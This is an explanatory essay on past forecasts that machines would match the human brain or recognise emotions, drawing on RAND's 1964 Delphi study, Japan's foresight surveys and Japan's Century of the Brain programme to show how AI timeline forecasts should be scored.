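# Past forecasts that machines would match the human brain or read human feelings, and what they teach about AI timelines

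## What did forecasters promise, and what would count as success?

Since the 1950s, scientists, companies and governments have predicted when machines would equal the human brain, copy it, or recognise what people feel. An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability, given as a date or as probabilities over dates. The most debated level is human-level AI, which can do nearly all the mental work people do. In *A brain in a supercomputer*, the neuroscientist Henry Markram (2009) told a conference audience that his field could build a simulated human brain within ten years. The research firm Gartner (2018) predicted that by 2022 personal devices would know more about a person's emotional state than the person's own family.

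Both dates have passed, but the forecasts are still hard to score because "build a brain" can mean at least four things and "know an emotional state" at least three. A forecaster can be right about one meaning and badly wrong about another.

### Four meanings of matching the brain

Neurons are the cells that carry electrical signals through the brain. National Geographic's *Will We Ever… Simulate the Brain?* puts the human count at 86 billion. Neurons communicate at synapses, junctions where a signal in one neuron releases chemicals that act on another. A human brain has roughly 100 trillion synapses.

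The simplest way for a computer to match the human brain is in speed, measured in operations per second. An operation is a single piece of arithmetic, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Brain-equivalent computing is the number of operations per second thought to be enough to do what a human brain does. Nobody can measure this number directly, so the estimates are rough. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and concluded that, more likely than not, 10¹⁵ operations per second (a million billion) is enough. The Fugaku supercomputer could already do about 400 times that.

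A second ambition is to copy the brain. The most literal copy would start with a connectome, a map of the neurons in all or part of a brain and the synapses that join them, and then turn that map into a running computer model. A brain simulation is any computer model of neurons and their connections, at any level of detail, and it need not behave like the brain it models. Whole brain emulation is far more demanding because the model must be accurate enough to reproduce the behaviour of one particular brain.

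Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, illustrate why the inner workings matter. They use "simulation" more narrowly, for a model that matches a system's outputs without reproducing what caused them. A language model, a program that learns from text to predict which words come next, will imitate a writer's style and repeat the writer's opinions if it is trained on their diary. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will most likely make one up, whereas an emulation of the writer's brain would find the memory or report that there was none. A diary holds far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain.

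Another measure of success is explanation, which is what many neuroscientists want. *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* is a parable in which a neuropsychologist collects a hundred computers that have been hit with a hammer in various places. She picks out the few with nothing wrong except the display and finds that they all have damaged video cards. She has learned that the display needs the video card, but she still has no idea how a computer works.

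Jonas and Kording (2017) tested much the same worry in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* They applied popular neuroscience analysis methods to a classic microprocessor, on which they could run any experiment they liked, to see whether the methods would reveal how the chip processes information. They chose a chip because engineers understand it at every level and can check the answer. With a brain, they point out, nobody could tell whether an explanation drawn from the data was sufficient or even correct.

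Finally, a machine might do what the brain does, by any means. Human-level AI fits this category because it is defined without reference to neurons. Carlsmith says explicitly that the most efficient way to perform a task need not resemble the brain's way.

One of these four can be achieved without the others. Fugaku had the speed in 2020, but owning it did not provide a copy of a brain, a theory of one, or a machine with a person's abilities. Carlsmith's estimate applies only "given the right software", and producing that software is most of the difficulty. Explanation could also be achieved alone, since a scientist might understand a mechanism perfectly and have no means of building it. Chess programs outperform every human player without copying a brain or explaining one.

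A simulation can match the size of a brain but have none of its abilities. Zanichelli and colleagues report runs on large computer clusters that approach human scale with much simplified biology. A true emulation of a person would by definition do what that person's brain does, so success at copying the brain would also mean success at matching its abilities. The emulation could still be too slow to be useful. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, observed in 1961 that one machine imitating another generally loses a great deal of speed, in remarks that Muehlhauser (2016) quotes in a study of past AI forecasts. Building an emulation also wouldn't explain how the brain works. Neuroscientists could stop, rewind and probe it, which would help them greatly, but they would only then be starting to work out the explanation.

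### Three meanings of reading feelings

Emotion recognition means inferring what a person feels from their face, voice, body signals or words. The term covers tasks that differ greatly in difficulty.

The modest goal is to name an expression. A program looks at a photograph of a scowl and outputs "angry", and its makers compare that output with the labels human viewers gave the same picture. What the person in the photograph felt doesn't affect the result, so an actor's scowl works as well as a real one.

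A person's felt state is what they actually feel, as distinct from the expression others see, and no camera records it. To check whether a machine has inferred it correctly, a tester needs evidence beyond the face, usually the person's own account. But people may misreport their feelings, be unable to name them, or prefer not to say. High accuracy on labelled photographs therefore shows very little about whether a machine can infer felt states.

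Responding fittingly to a feeling is also different from reading it. A reply to the message "my dog died this morning" can be kind and well judged without a face or voice to go on. A device can read a feeling correctly and still respond badly, for instance by showing an advertisement when it detects that its owner is miserable. The person who receives a response is the natural judge of whether it is fitting.

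Gartner's forecast did not distinguish between these. Its analyst said objects would "detect, analyze, process and respond to" emotional states. The forecast used a family's knowledge as its standard but offered no way to measure what a family knows.

### Five verdicts and the rules for reaching them

Every dated forecast can take one of five labels.

- *Met*: the thing existed by the stated date, and the forecaster either named no method or named the one that worked.
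- *Met by another route*: the thing existed by the date, but the forecaster had expected it to come by a different method.
- *Missed*: the date passed without it. Arriving late is still a miss, though the length of the delay is worth knowing. In 1957 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon gave computers ten years to take the world chess championship, and they needed several decades.
- *Not yet due*: the inventor Ray Kurzweil has a bet with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor on whether a machine will pass the Turing test, a test of whether it can pass for human in conversation, by 2029.
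- *Too vague to score*: sensible people with all the facts in front of them would still disagree about whether it happened.

"Met by another route" is a separate category because a forecaster who predicted the right outcome but the wrong method has shown little understanding of what was driving events. The correct outcome is therefore weak evidence for the next date that forecaster gives.

To decide whether a forecast succeeded, we need a date, a threshold and a judge. The date is the one the forecaster gave, or the latest date if the forecaster gave a range. By 1970, the mathematician I. J. Good expected a machine far beyond any human intellect in about 1994, give or take ten years, so the deadline for his forecast was 2004.

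Most of the difficulty in judging these forecasts comes from unclear thresholds for success. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* gives examples of both precise and vague forecasts. A forecaster in 1972 wrote that carbon dioxide in the air would reach 380 parts per million by 2000, which anyone can check against measurements. Another in 1964 expected "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, but it is unclear whether a machine that did well on IQ tests and could do nothing else would count. The study sensibly still judges a vague forecast if every reasonable reading of it leads to the same verdict.

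Researchers have never agreed on what counts as simulating a brain. In November 2009 the IBM researcher Dharmendra Modha announced a program that simulated a cat's brain, and the work won a major supercomputing prize. Markram, another leading figure in the field, called it a "hoax" and a "scam" in an open letter to IBM, as Scientific American's *When Will We Be Able to Build Brains Like Ours?* recounts. Without an agreed standard, the only workable rule is to hold forecasters to what they wrote at the time. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) insist on this in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, because people misremember their own predictions as better than they were.

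The same paper shows how much a forecaster's score can depend on who grades it, so the judge has to be someone other than the forecaster. Kurzweil published a book in 1999 with many predictions for 2009. Armstrong and colleagues split them into 172 statements and gave them in random order to nine volunteers, allowing two extra years for each prediction to come true. The volunteers rated 42% true or weakly true and 46% false or weakly false, and could not classify the rest. Investigations that Kurzweil had commissioned scored him at 102 out of 108 in one count and 127 out of 147 in another. Armstrong and colleagues were rather impressed by the 42%, since many of the statements were specific, but not by the self-assessment. Luu reviewed the records of several futurists and found that the poor forecasters habitually assessed themselves this way, picking out a few predictions that were right,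 or that "vaguely sounded similar" to something right, and using them to promote their next predictions.

None of these labels measures how reasonable a forecast was. If someone gives each of several events a 50% chance, about half of them should fail to happen, but Open Philanthropy found that long-range forecasters rarely said how confident they were in numbers. The labels also don't account for difficulty, so a forecaster can get a good record by predicting that next year will be much like this one.

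### Why a list of famous failures misleads

Famous examples can't show how often forecasters are right, because they leave out the forecasts that nobody bothered to remember. Even pages of embarrassing predictions would not prove that nobody can forecast AI. Open Philanthropy notes that both sides argue from such examples, with those who believe in long-range forecasting listing a few prescient forecasts and those who don't listing a few disasters. Markram's promise is well known partly because it was, in the words of Scientific American's *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations*, "a sound bite that traveled around the world", while a neuroscientist who said in 2009 that the job would take a century made no headlines.

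Published forecasts are biased toward early dates even before anyone compiles them. *Publication biases toward shorter predictions*, by AI Impacts, a research group that collects AI forecasts, gives several reasons. People tend to state views that they think others don't hold. Those who expect human-level AI in a decade have more reason to write about it than those who expect it in a century. And people often don't count a prediction that something won't happen as a forecast. One database recorded the 2029 bet as a prediction by Kurzweil but recorded nothing for Kapor, who bet against him. The group also imagines ten people writing books about the year 2050, each expecting human-level AI in a different decade of the century. Only those who expect it before 2050 would mention it, so a later reader would count only early dates.

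To measure this, the group compared the median forecast in published statements with the median in surveys, where people answer because they were asked. The median is the middle forecast when all are ordered from earliest to latest. The survey median was later by less than a decade.

Career choice also biases forecasts, since people who think a problem will soon be solved are more likely to work on it. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* found that researchers working specifically on human-level AI gave a median date about two decades earlier than other AI researchers did. AI Impacts concedes that it can't rule out that the researchers with earlier dates simply knew more. Some of the gap may therefore reflect knowledge, so two decades is something like an upper limit on the bias between those groups.

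Even the quotations are less reliable than they look. Simon's 1960 prediction that machines would within twenty years be capable of "any work that a man can do" is often quoted, but Muehlhauser found that Simon argued in the same passage that people would keep their advantage in many jobs. A 1970 *Life* article quotes the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as promising a machine of average human intelligence in three to eight years, but Minsky denied having said it. Muehlhauser also found that, in a standard collection of 65 forecasts of human-level AI, about 70% came from three groups: the first AI scientists, a close circle of futurists from the 1990s, and people one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012. Most early AI papers gave no date, and doubters may have had less reason to give one.

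A better method is to pick the forecasters first and then score all their predictions. Karnofsky (2022), in *The track record of futurists seems fine*, did this with Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, chosen because they were the "Big Three" of science fiction and not for their foresight. A research firm searched about a third of their non-fiction for predictions. Asimov and Clarke got roughly half right. Heinlein got about 35% right, including safe predictions such as the absence of time travel. Kott and Perconti (2025), in *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?*, report 76% or better for forecasts in their field. The forecasts differed too much in difficulty for these figures to be ranked, but all are far above the near-zero accuracy that a collection of famously bad predictions suggests. Forecasters also underestimate progress, though those errors seldom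 become famous. According to an analysis from Open Philanthropy, entrants in a prize tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus underestimated progress on AI benchmarks.

A 1972 poll helps show how much of the early optimism about AI was real and how much comes from the way people collected forecasts. It surveyed 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field, and Muehlhauser reports that 42% thought machines with adult human intelligence were more than fifty years away. *Self assessment in expert AI predictions* finds this group markedly more pessimistic than the experts who chose to publish dates, though this is a single poll and the difference could partly be an artefact of how the graph groups the years. Still, 27% of those polled, about eighteen people, wrongly predicted twenty years or less, even though they had not been selected for making quotable predictions.

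## How did government surveys of experts do on brains and emotions?

Surveys avoid some of the bias toward early dates that affects published forecasts. Government researchers in Japan have surveyed experts about the next thirty years of science and technology roughly every five years since 1971. They use the Delphi method, in which experts answer a questionnaire at least twice and see a summary of everyone's answers before each new round. Staff at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, began developing the method in the late 1940s.

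### How a Delphi survey works

Gordon and Helmer (1964), in *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, used the method to forecast up to fifty years ahead. They approached about 150 people, and 82 answered at least one questionnaire. Just over half of the respondents were RAND staff or consultants. The six panels covered scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war, and weapons. Each panel received four questionnaires, about two months apart.

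The experts answered by post because Gordon and Helmer feared that in a meeting a good talker would sway the others, and that people would cling to opinions they had stated in public. They also wanted to reduce the majority's influence, though they admitted that showing people the group's answers still put some pressure on them to agree.

For the science panel, the procedure went like this:

1. Panel members listed inventions that they thought the world urgently needed and could have within fifty years. Gordon and Helmer boiled the replies down to 49 items.
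2. For each item, every expert spread 100% of probability over a series of future periods. From this, Gordon and Helmer worked out the year by which that expert gave the invention an even chance. They then took the median of those years, and the quartiles, which mark off the earliest and latest quarters of the answers.
3. The panel largely agreed on ten items, and anyone who disagreed strongly could object. Gordon and Helmer chose 17 of the other 39, reworded some of them and asked again, this time wanting reasons from people whose dates were unusually early or late.
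4. The last questionnaire set out the majority's view and the dissenters' reasons, and asked for final dates.

The panel's opinions converged when Gordon and Helmer repeated a question, with the gap between the quartiles typically shrinking to about five-eighths of its original width. But the median could also move a long way. For the widespread, socially accepted use of drugs to change a person's personality, the median date was 2050 in the second round, 2000 in the third and 1983 in the fourth, although nothing about drugs had changed in those four months or so. Gordon and Helmer suspected that clearer wording had helped to narrow the range of answers, but were less sure that it explained the shift in the median.

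They also found a regular pattern in how much the experts disagreed. If the median date for an event was *x* years away, the middle half of the answers ran, on average, from about two-thirds of *x* to five-thirds of *x*. For an event expected in 2000, 36 years off, the range was 1988 to 2024. Some panels also gave the year by which they were 90% confident the event would have happened, and it was typically 1.8 times as far away as the year for even odds. The experts were fairly open about their uncertainty, but Gordon and Helmer left most of it out when they condensed the medians into short sketches of the world in 1984 and 2000.

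### What RAND's panels expected of brains and computers

The sketch for 2000 contains the "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" that Open Philanthropy gave as an example of a vague forecast. The question behind the phrase ended up much more precise. The automation panel first had to date "computing machines becoming the most significant intelligence on earth", and at least a quarter of the answers were "never". Gordon and Helmer then replaced this with a machine that comprehends standard IQ tests and scores above 150, and the median answer was 1995. In the last round they explained that "comprehend" meant only that the machine could respond to questions printed in English, perhaps with diagrams. The median moved to 1990, with half the answers between 1984 and 2000.

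Under that definition, a machine that could pass IQ tests and do nothing else would count, so the forecast can be scored, and it was wrong. No program in 2000 could read a standard test and score above 150, and general-purpose programs that could take in both the text and the diagrams appeared only in the 2020s. A typical 90% date would also have been too early. The panel's median date was 26 years away, and a 90% date is typically 1.8 times as far away as the median, which gives 47 years, or about 2011.

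The method worked as intended here. The panel reached a fairly narrow consensus on a clear question, but it was still wrong by decades. Much of the apparent progress toward agreement came from replacing a hard question with an easier one.

Two panels estimated when "man-machine symbiosis" would arrive, meaning that a person could extend their intelligence through a direct electromechanical link between brain and computer. The automation panel's median was 2010 and the science panel's was 2020. Neither forecast came true. By 2020 a small number of paralysed volunteers had used brain implants to move cursors and robotic arms, but the implants restored lost abilities and had not made anyone more intelligent. The panels had at least acknowledged how little they knew, with at least a quarter of the science panel answering "never" and a quarter of the automation panel answering 1985 or earlier.

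The science panel disagreed even more about educating people by recording information directly on the brain. A quarter of the members expected it by 1997, at least a quarter said "never", and the median was the year 2600. That date has not yet arrived, but a forecast more than six centuries ahead is of little use to a planner, except as evidence that the experts had no idea. Gordon and Helmer's picture of 1984 also included automatic translating machines, but machines good enough for general use came decades later. None of the panels' final lists included a machine that recognises feelings, though the weapons panel's list did include mind reading.

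Other predictions in the study were more accurate. RAND's *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* (2020) reports that many came true, and mentions artificial organs and oral contraceptives. The prediction about contraceptives deserves little credit, because the pill had been on sale in the United States since 1960.

Gordon and Helmer thought that perhaps a majority of the questions in their experiment were ambiguous, and they regretted asking for a specific date for things that were bound to develop gradually. Japan's surveys had the same problem, which affects most of their questions about the brain.

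### Japan's score of 70%

*Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?* (Yokoo, 2011) describes how Japan has tested its old forecasts. In two rounds of surveys, experts rate the importance of each topic, a one-sentence description of a future development, and say when they expect it to happen. The median date becomes the forecast. The first survey had 644 topics and the fifth, in 1992, had 1,149. The surveys drew between 1,316 and 2,482 responses each.

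In 2009, twelve panels formed for the ninth survey judged whether the topics from the first five surveys had been "fully realized", "partially realized" or "not realized". A topic was "partially realized" if some of its contents had come about, or if it had come about from some points of view but not others. The panels did not try to date each development, because many topics had no single correct year.

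About 70% of the topics in Japan's surveys were at least partially realized. This is higher than the success rates of the science-fiction writers Karnofsky studied, but the comparison favors the surveys because Asimov and Clarke weren't given credit for being partly right. Yokoo also reports that older surveys have a larger share of fully realized topics, while the unrealized share stays at around 30%. Partially realized topics therefore make up more of the 70% in newer surveys.

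The figure can also be unfair to the forecasters. Experts in 1992 expected an international ISDN network, which sends data over digital telephone lines, to cover almost every country by 2004. The panels marked this forecast unrealized because another technology had taken ISDN's place, even though people could by then exchange data with other countries over the internet. Yokoo attributes about 30% of the failures in the 1987 and 1992 surveys to alternative technologies. This cause came up most often in computing and communications.

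In 1977 the experts expected people to be able to program computers by voice by 1996. The forecast missed, and the panels in 2009 put this down to a lack of need. That explanation also looks odd now. Programmers describe the software they want in ordinary language and leave an AI model to write it, so the need was there once the technology was good enough.

Yokoo uses biology to illustrate two further weaknesses of the method. Taking the median hides the few people who see a breakthrough coming, and a breakthrough can make forecasts outdated soon after the experts give them. In the 1997 survey, the experts forecast the cloning of livestock from body cells for 2015. They had filled in the questionnaires just before scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a sheep cloned that way.

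The forecast date for an advance can also keep getting later. In 1977, the experts expected a way to prevent the spread of cancer through the body by 1993. In 1982 they expected it by 1999 or 2003, in 1987 by 2002 or 2005, and in 1992 by 2007 or 2011. (The later surveys have two dates because they placed the topic in two fields.) The ninth survey gave 2023 for the technique and 2032 for its general use in clinics. For more than thirty years, the experts kept predicting success in roughly fifteen or twenty years. Each survey looked reasonable by itself, but comparing them shows that the dates carried almost no information.

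### Five brain topics from 1992

Yokoo lists thirteen topics from the 1992 survey that the panels judged to have arrived more than five years early. Five of them concern the brain or nerve cells. The last column of the table shows whether the development described had arrived by the year the experts gave, which is a stricter test.

| Topic | Forecast year | Panels' verdict at the end of 2009 | Verdict at the forecast year |
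|---|---|---|---|
| AI that mimics the brain's thought process | 2017 | Partially realized | Missed |
| The neurobiological basis of human emotion clarified | 2017 | Partially realized | Too vague to score |
| The link between thought and the activity of neurons clarified | 2018 | Partially realized | Too vague to score |
| Circuitry that connects to nerve or brain cells, used for artificial eyesight | 2019 | Partially realized | Met |
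| An interface that directly connects brain and computer | 2020 | Partially realized | Met |

If anything, the panels judged the interface too strictly. In 2004 surgeons in the United States implanted electrodes in the brain of a paralysed man, who then moved a computer cursor by imagining the movement. The topic covered only the development of an interface, so it had been fully realised by 2009, well ahead of 2020. Artificial eyesight was further behind. The Argus II, an implant that sends signals from a camera to the retina, was in trials in 2009 and received European approval in 2011. It gave blind patients only a crude form of sight, but that was enough to meet the topic's wording.

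The forecast about emotion is harder to judge. By 2009, animal experiments had traced much of the circuitry involved in learning to fear something. But neuroscientists still argue about whether fear and anger have their own circuits or whether the brain assembles each emotion from more general parts. The forecast was certain to come true if "clarified" means only that scientists know more than they did in 1992, but it failed if the word means that they have an account most of them accept.

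The topic about thought and neurons is ambiguous in the same way. In 2008, researchers in California could work out from a brain scan which of a set of photographs a volunteer was looking at. This kind of decoding, which has improved a great deal since, links what goes on in the mind to what goes on in the brain. But a decoder can match patterns without anyone understanding how the brain produces a thought.

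AI that mimics the brain's thought process looks just as vague, but the forecast date helps narrow its meaning. Loosely read, it could mean AI that uses networks inspired by neurons, but researchers already had those in 1992. Experts who put the topic 25 years away must have meant something stronger, either a machine that reproduces the way the brain thinks or one that thinks about as well as people do. Neither existed in 2017. Today's language models can solve many problems that require thought, but they came later, and nobody designed them from an account of human thinking. The people who answered in 1992 seem to have expected such an account to matter, yet their median forecasts had AI imitating thought in 2017, a year before scientists would explain how neurons produce it.

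The panels gave their verdict of "partially realized" around the time of the dispute over IBM's supposed cat brain, so they had no agreed standard to apply.

The two clear successes are both devices, perhaps because an engineer can put electrodes in the brain and find useful signals by trial and error, without a theory of what the brain is doing. The other three topics depended on such a theory, or at least the experts thought so.

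### What "partially realized" does to a score

The panels judged that the experts of 1992 were right about all five brain topics but too cautious about each one. On the stricter test, the experts were right about two. The gap exists mostly because the panels compared the experts' dates for a finished development with the first signs of it. If a development forecast for 2017 shows its first signs in 2009, that doesn't make the forecast eight years too cautious.

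Other topics on the list of early arrivals show how generously the panels could apply the label. One forecast for 2016 was that cleaner energy and lower emissions of heat would help bring the Earth's heat budget into balance. The panels judged this, too, "partially realized" by the end of 2009, when the planet was still gaining heat. The list also includes space tourism and an understanding of ageing that doctors could apply in therapy. The panels judged all thirteen topics on the list only partially realized.

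Yokoo draws a different lesson from the topics that came early, suggesting that experts in the life sciences have fallen into a habit of assuming that everything takes a long time. The 1992 survey had 46 life-science topics with forecast dates after 2010, and the panels judged 29 of them at least partially realized by the end of 2009. In energy and in space, only one or two topics had come early. The histories of cloning and the brain-computer interface give Yokoo's explanation some support, but the wording of the topics probably explains part of the difference. Three of the thirteen early topics require only that scientists "clarify" something, which almost any research does to some degree, while a topic about a new kind of power station requires one that produces power.

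Once a topic has been rated "partially realized", it is also very difficult for it to count as a failure. The label helps a ministry judge whether its surveys pointed researchers in a sensible direction, which was Yokoo's question, but it is a poor guide to how far to trust a forecast date. The 70% is therefore an upper limit on how accurate the surveys' dates were.

### The emotion chip and the disappearance of AI

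Japanese experts also considered an "AI chip" that can understand emotions, a topic that appeared in the 1997, 2001 and 2005 surveys. It is among the 122 results that Kishimoto and Tomizawa (2025), in *生成AIや人工知能に関するデルファイ調査検索による科学技術予測の推移*, found by searching the database of all the surveys, which holds about 10,000 topics, for "AI" and its Japanese equivalent. The chip's importance score fell from 64 to 59 and then to 49. Kishimoto and Tomizawa treat a score of 80 or more as high.

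The topic is too vague to score, whatever its forecast year. A chip that labels a smile as happy might count as understanding emotions, or the chip might have to identify what the person felt. The word "chip" is also a problem, because programs that respond to emotion run on ordinary processors and general AI chips. If the forecast comes true, it will probably be without a special emotion chip.

By 2005 this was the only topic in the whole survey that mentioned AI. Five years later there were none.

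| Survey | 1987 | 1992 | 1997 | 2001 | 2005 | 2010 | 2015 | 2019 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topics that mention AI | 13 | 14 | 10 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 29 | 44 |

Kishimoto and Tomizawa connect the two peaks with periods of enthusiasm about AI that began around 1980 and 2010. The surveys lag behind because the organisers choose the topics a few years before they publish. A search for two terms will miss topics that describe a clever machine in other words, so the zero in 2010 doesn't prove that nobody was thinking about the subject. Still, the ninth survey came just before the field began its fastest period of progress, and none of its topics mentioned AI. The same survey's panels decided that AI had partially mimicked human thought.

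RAND's panels began by writing their own lists of inventions, while most of the experts in Japan could only answer questions the organisers had selected. If AI is out of fashion when the organisers draw up the list, the survey will have no forecasts about it, however much the experts know, and adding more rounds can't fix this.

The experts could imagine useful AI without seeing how much it would matter. In the 1987 survey, they gave importance scores of 90 to robots for work in space and 89 to AI for the safe operation of aircraft. AI that mimics the brain's thought process scored 77, and 69 when it was rated again in 1992. The experts gave lower scores to three topics that fairly describe what people now use chatbots for. An AI that would give advice at home to parents and children scored 30 in 1987, the lowest of all 122 topics. A conversational AI that offers hints for new ideas scored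 49 in 1992 and 46 in 1997, and an AI teacher that answers questions scored about as low.

Experts took general-purpose AI much more seriously in the 2025 survey. They gave a score of 79 to an AI that outperforms experts across many fields, 78 to measures for dealing with the arrival of AI that surpasses humans, and 72 to an AI that forms and tests hypotheses. But they gave higher scores to practical matters, such as using AI to create jobs and halve working hours (86) and preventing the spread of false information (85). A personal AI that acts as a family doctor, tutor, trainer and secretary scored 76, far above the simpler 1987 version. In Kishimoto and Tomizawa's summary, none of the 44 topics is about understanding emotions.

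These scores are not probabilities. Yokoo found that topics of low importance were generally less likely to come about, but noted exceptions in computing and communications, and chatbots are now a prominent one.

### American visions for 2022

In December 2001 the US National Science Foundation and Department of Commerce held a workshop on combining nanotechnology, biotechnology, computing and the study of the mind. Its report, *Converging Technologies for Improving Human Performance* (2002), edited by Mihail Roco and William Bainbridge, listed twenty benefits that might arrive within ten to twenty years, or by 2022 at the latest.

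The workshop lacked the safeguards of a Delphi survey. Contributors signed their visions, and the workshop held no anonymous rounds, which might have exposed disagreement about the dates. The report also recommended a national research programme in the same fields, and modest expectations would not have helped the case for it.

Most of the visions about minds are too vague to score. One was that robots and software agents would become far more useful because they would work in ways compatible with people's goals, awareness and personality. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, a few weeks before the deadline, could be counted as a success, though a sceptic could object that it had no reliable grasp of what its users wanted. Another vision was that ordinary people would make better decisions because they would have a far better understanding of the mental, social and biological forces acting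 on their lives. The report gave no way of measuring this. No vision on the list gave a date for a machine that would recognise feelings.

The exception is the forecast of a fast, direct connection between brains and machines that would transform factory work, control cars and secure military superiority. This forecast was clearly wrong, since in 2022 such brain implants were still experimental and only a few dozen people had ever received one.

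RAND's panels, the Japanese experts and the American workshop all expected a link between brain and computer, with dates between 2010 and 2022. The verdicts on their forecasts differ because each group expected the link to do something different. The Japanese forecast required only that the link exist, and it was met. RAND's required the link to make people more intelligent, and the American one required it to change industry and war.

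## Why did the large public brain projects miss their goals?

In the late 1990s the Japanese government began paying researchers to build a machine that could think like a brain, and in 2013 the European Union agreed to fund a simulation of the whole human brain. Both projects missed their main goals. They received far less money than their founders had planned for, but the researchers also lacked knowledge about brains that a bigger budget might not have given them.

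### Japan's Century of the Brain

In August 1996 a committee at Japan's Science and Technology Agency called for a "Century of the Brain" and proposed spending two trillion yen, about $20 billion, on brain research over twenty years. The following May, an advisory council to the prime minister divided the research into three areas: Understanding the Brain, Protecting the Brain (from disease and ageing) and Creating the Brain. Creating the Brain aimed in the long term to develop "brain-style" computers with "human-like intellectual and emotional capabilities", as the neuroscientist Mitsuo Kawato recounts in *From “Understanding the Brain by Creating the Brain” toward Manipulative Neuroscience*.

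Supporters of this approach thought AI had disappointed because its designers knew too little about brains. In *Brain Science in Japan* (1997), Kim argued that symbolic AI, which tries to write thinking as explicit rules, rested on "an unrealistic hope". Kim expected engineers to do better by finding out how the brain solves a problem and copying its method. They might start with cameras that recognise faces and computers that understand ordinary language, and end with self-conscious robots.

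The timetable was mostly a schedule for reviews. *뇌과학 시대를 위해 일본이 해야할 시책과 방법에 대한 전문가들의 제안* (Cho, 1997) summarises a plan with two ten-year halves, each divided into five-year stages with their own goals. The first half would mainly build up institutes, staff and equipment, at about 100 billion yen a year. Neither Cho nor Kim gives a target year for any particular machine, but Kim says the goals as a whole were meant to take twenty years, which puts the deadline at about 2017.

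Even that date was partly a political compromise. Masao Ito, the first director of the new Brain Science Institute at RIKEN, a government research organisation, had told the government that it had to commit for thirty years. Ince (1998), in *Centurion of the cerebrum*, reports that the government would commit to only twenty.

The institute opened in October 1997, with plans for 99 researchers and engineers in 18 teams, according to The Japan Times' *Nation's first brain research center opens* (1997). Kim believed the government had secured the 100 billion yen a year for the first decade, which would have been ten times what Japan was then spending on brain science, but it had not. Kawato puts the national budget for 2005 at 18 billion yen, less than a fifth of the planned amount, and says spending had been falling since 2000.

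Kim had also warned that most of the goals were too ambitious and too ambiguous. Kim says Japan's earlier Fifth Generation computer project, a government attempt to build AI, failed almost completely because it had no concrete, measurable goals.

In 2004 RIKEN asked a committee of fifteen, led by the brain theorist Michael Arbib, to review its Creating the Brain laboratories. RIKEN BSI News' *International Workshop and Review Committee Meeting for Creating the Brain* (2005) reports that the committee praised some of the laboratories as international leaders but found that progress had fallen short of the initial targets, which included advancing the study of "computers and robots with knowledge and emotion". The committee acknowledged that the work was inherently difficult, but also blamed weak leadership, too little contact with industry, the lack of a shared goal, and too little collaboration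 between laboratories.

The committee also complained that some theorists spent too much effort on experiments. Five years earlier, reviewers had told the theorists to work more closely with experimenters. Shun-ichi Amari, in *The New Perspective of the Brain-Style Information Systems Research Group*, had praised one theoretical laboratory for having the courage to run its own experiments. The theorists may have taken that advice too far, but the reversal also suggests that nobody knew which mix of theory and experiment would lead to a brain-style computer.

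Amari gave a much more favourable assessment of a separate grant programme, also called Creating the Brain, which paid 6.2 billion yen to twelve teams chosen from 141 applications. Amari supervised it for the funding agency JST and by the end was also director of the RIKEN institute. In JST's *研究領域「脳を創る」研究領域事後評価用資料* (2005), Amari called the results excellent. They included a robot that could see and react faster than a person, a talking robot, a widely useful method of analysing and altering speech, and chips that could be combined into a network of 10,000 artificial neurons. The grants produced good research but no computer with human-like abilities. However, Amari was judging whether they had established a new field of research, while Arbib's committee compared the laboratories it reviewed with their original targets.

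### The knowledge neuroscience wasn't supplying

Ten years after the programme began, Kawato thought research was still far from a brain-style computer. Companies were selling millions of artificial retina chips and "neuro" home appliances that could learn, but computers remained far worse than people at understanding language and scenes, handling objects and using common sense.

Kawato mainly blamed the kind of facts that neuroscientists were collecting, such as which ability a person loses when part of the brain is destroyed, which molecules a function depends on, and which neurons become more active during a task. He considered these facts "nearly useless" for working out how the brain processes information, at least in enough detail for an engineer to copy. They can still be very useful in medicine, for example to a surgeon who needs to know which part of the brain to avoid.

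One of the twelve grants illustrates the problem. JST's *Creating the Brain* lists it as "The Construction of a Language Acquisition Device Based on Language Function in the Brain". The three papers that the team put forward as its best work used brain scans and magnetic stimulation to show that a region in the left frontal lobe specialises in grammar. This was an important finding about people, but it was of little use to engineers.

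Kawato's own work on the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps to control movement, shows what more useful knowledge would look like. When someone reaches for a cup and misses, the eyes can see the error, but nothing tells the brain which commands it should have sent to the muscles. In the 1980s Kawato and colleagues proposed a solution:

1. A network in the cerebellum turns the intended movement into muscle commands before the movement starts.
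2. A cruder circuit detects how far the movement is going wrong and sends corrective commands.
3. The corrections go to the muscles, but the cerebellum also receives a copy and uses it to adjust its network. With practice, the arm needs less correction.

This is a procedure, so engineers can program it. Kawato's group used it in robots. One humanoid performed more than thirty tasks, including juggling three balls and playing air hockey, with software based at least roughly on principles from the brain. Recordings from monkeys' brains during eye movements also fitted the theory. But after about 25 years of work, Kawato still described the theory as controversial. Neuroscientists could record the signals in a whole circuit, but they couldn't yet change the information those signals carried to see whether learning changed too. The theory also dealt with controlling movement, which is very different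 from human-like intellect and emotion.

If Kawato is right, the missing money probably wouldn't have saved the programme, because the laboratories could have spent five times as much and produced five times as many facts of the same kind. In RIKEN BSI (2004), RIKEN's outside advisers described an institute "of world-wide stature" but urged a major restructuring of Creating the Brain, so good brain research evidently didn't lead to brain-like machines by itself.

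Japan then kept funding neuroscience but stopped organising it around a brain-like computer. RIKEN split the area into a group for computational neuroscience and another for brain-style computing. According to AMED, Japan's medical research agency, a government programme that began in fiscal 2008 aimed to help everyone live in good physical and mental health. The next large project, Brain/MINDS, began in 2014 and aimed to study primate brains, find the circuits involved in disorders such as dementia and depression, and bring basic and clinical researchers together.

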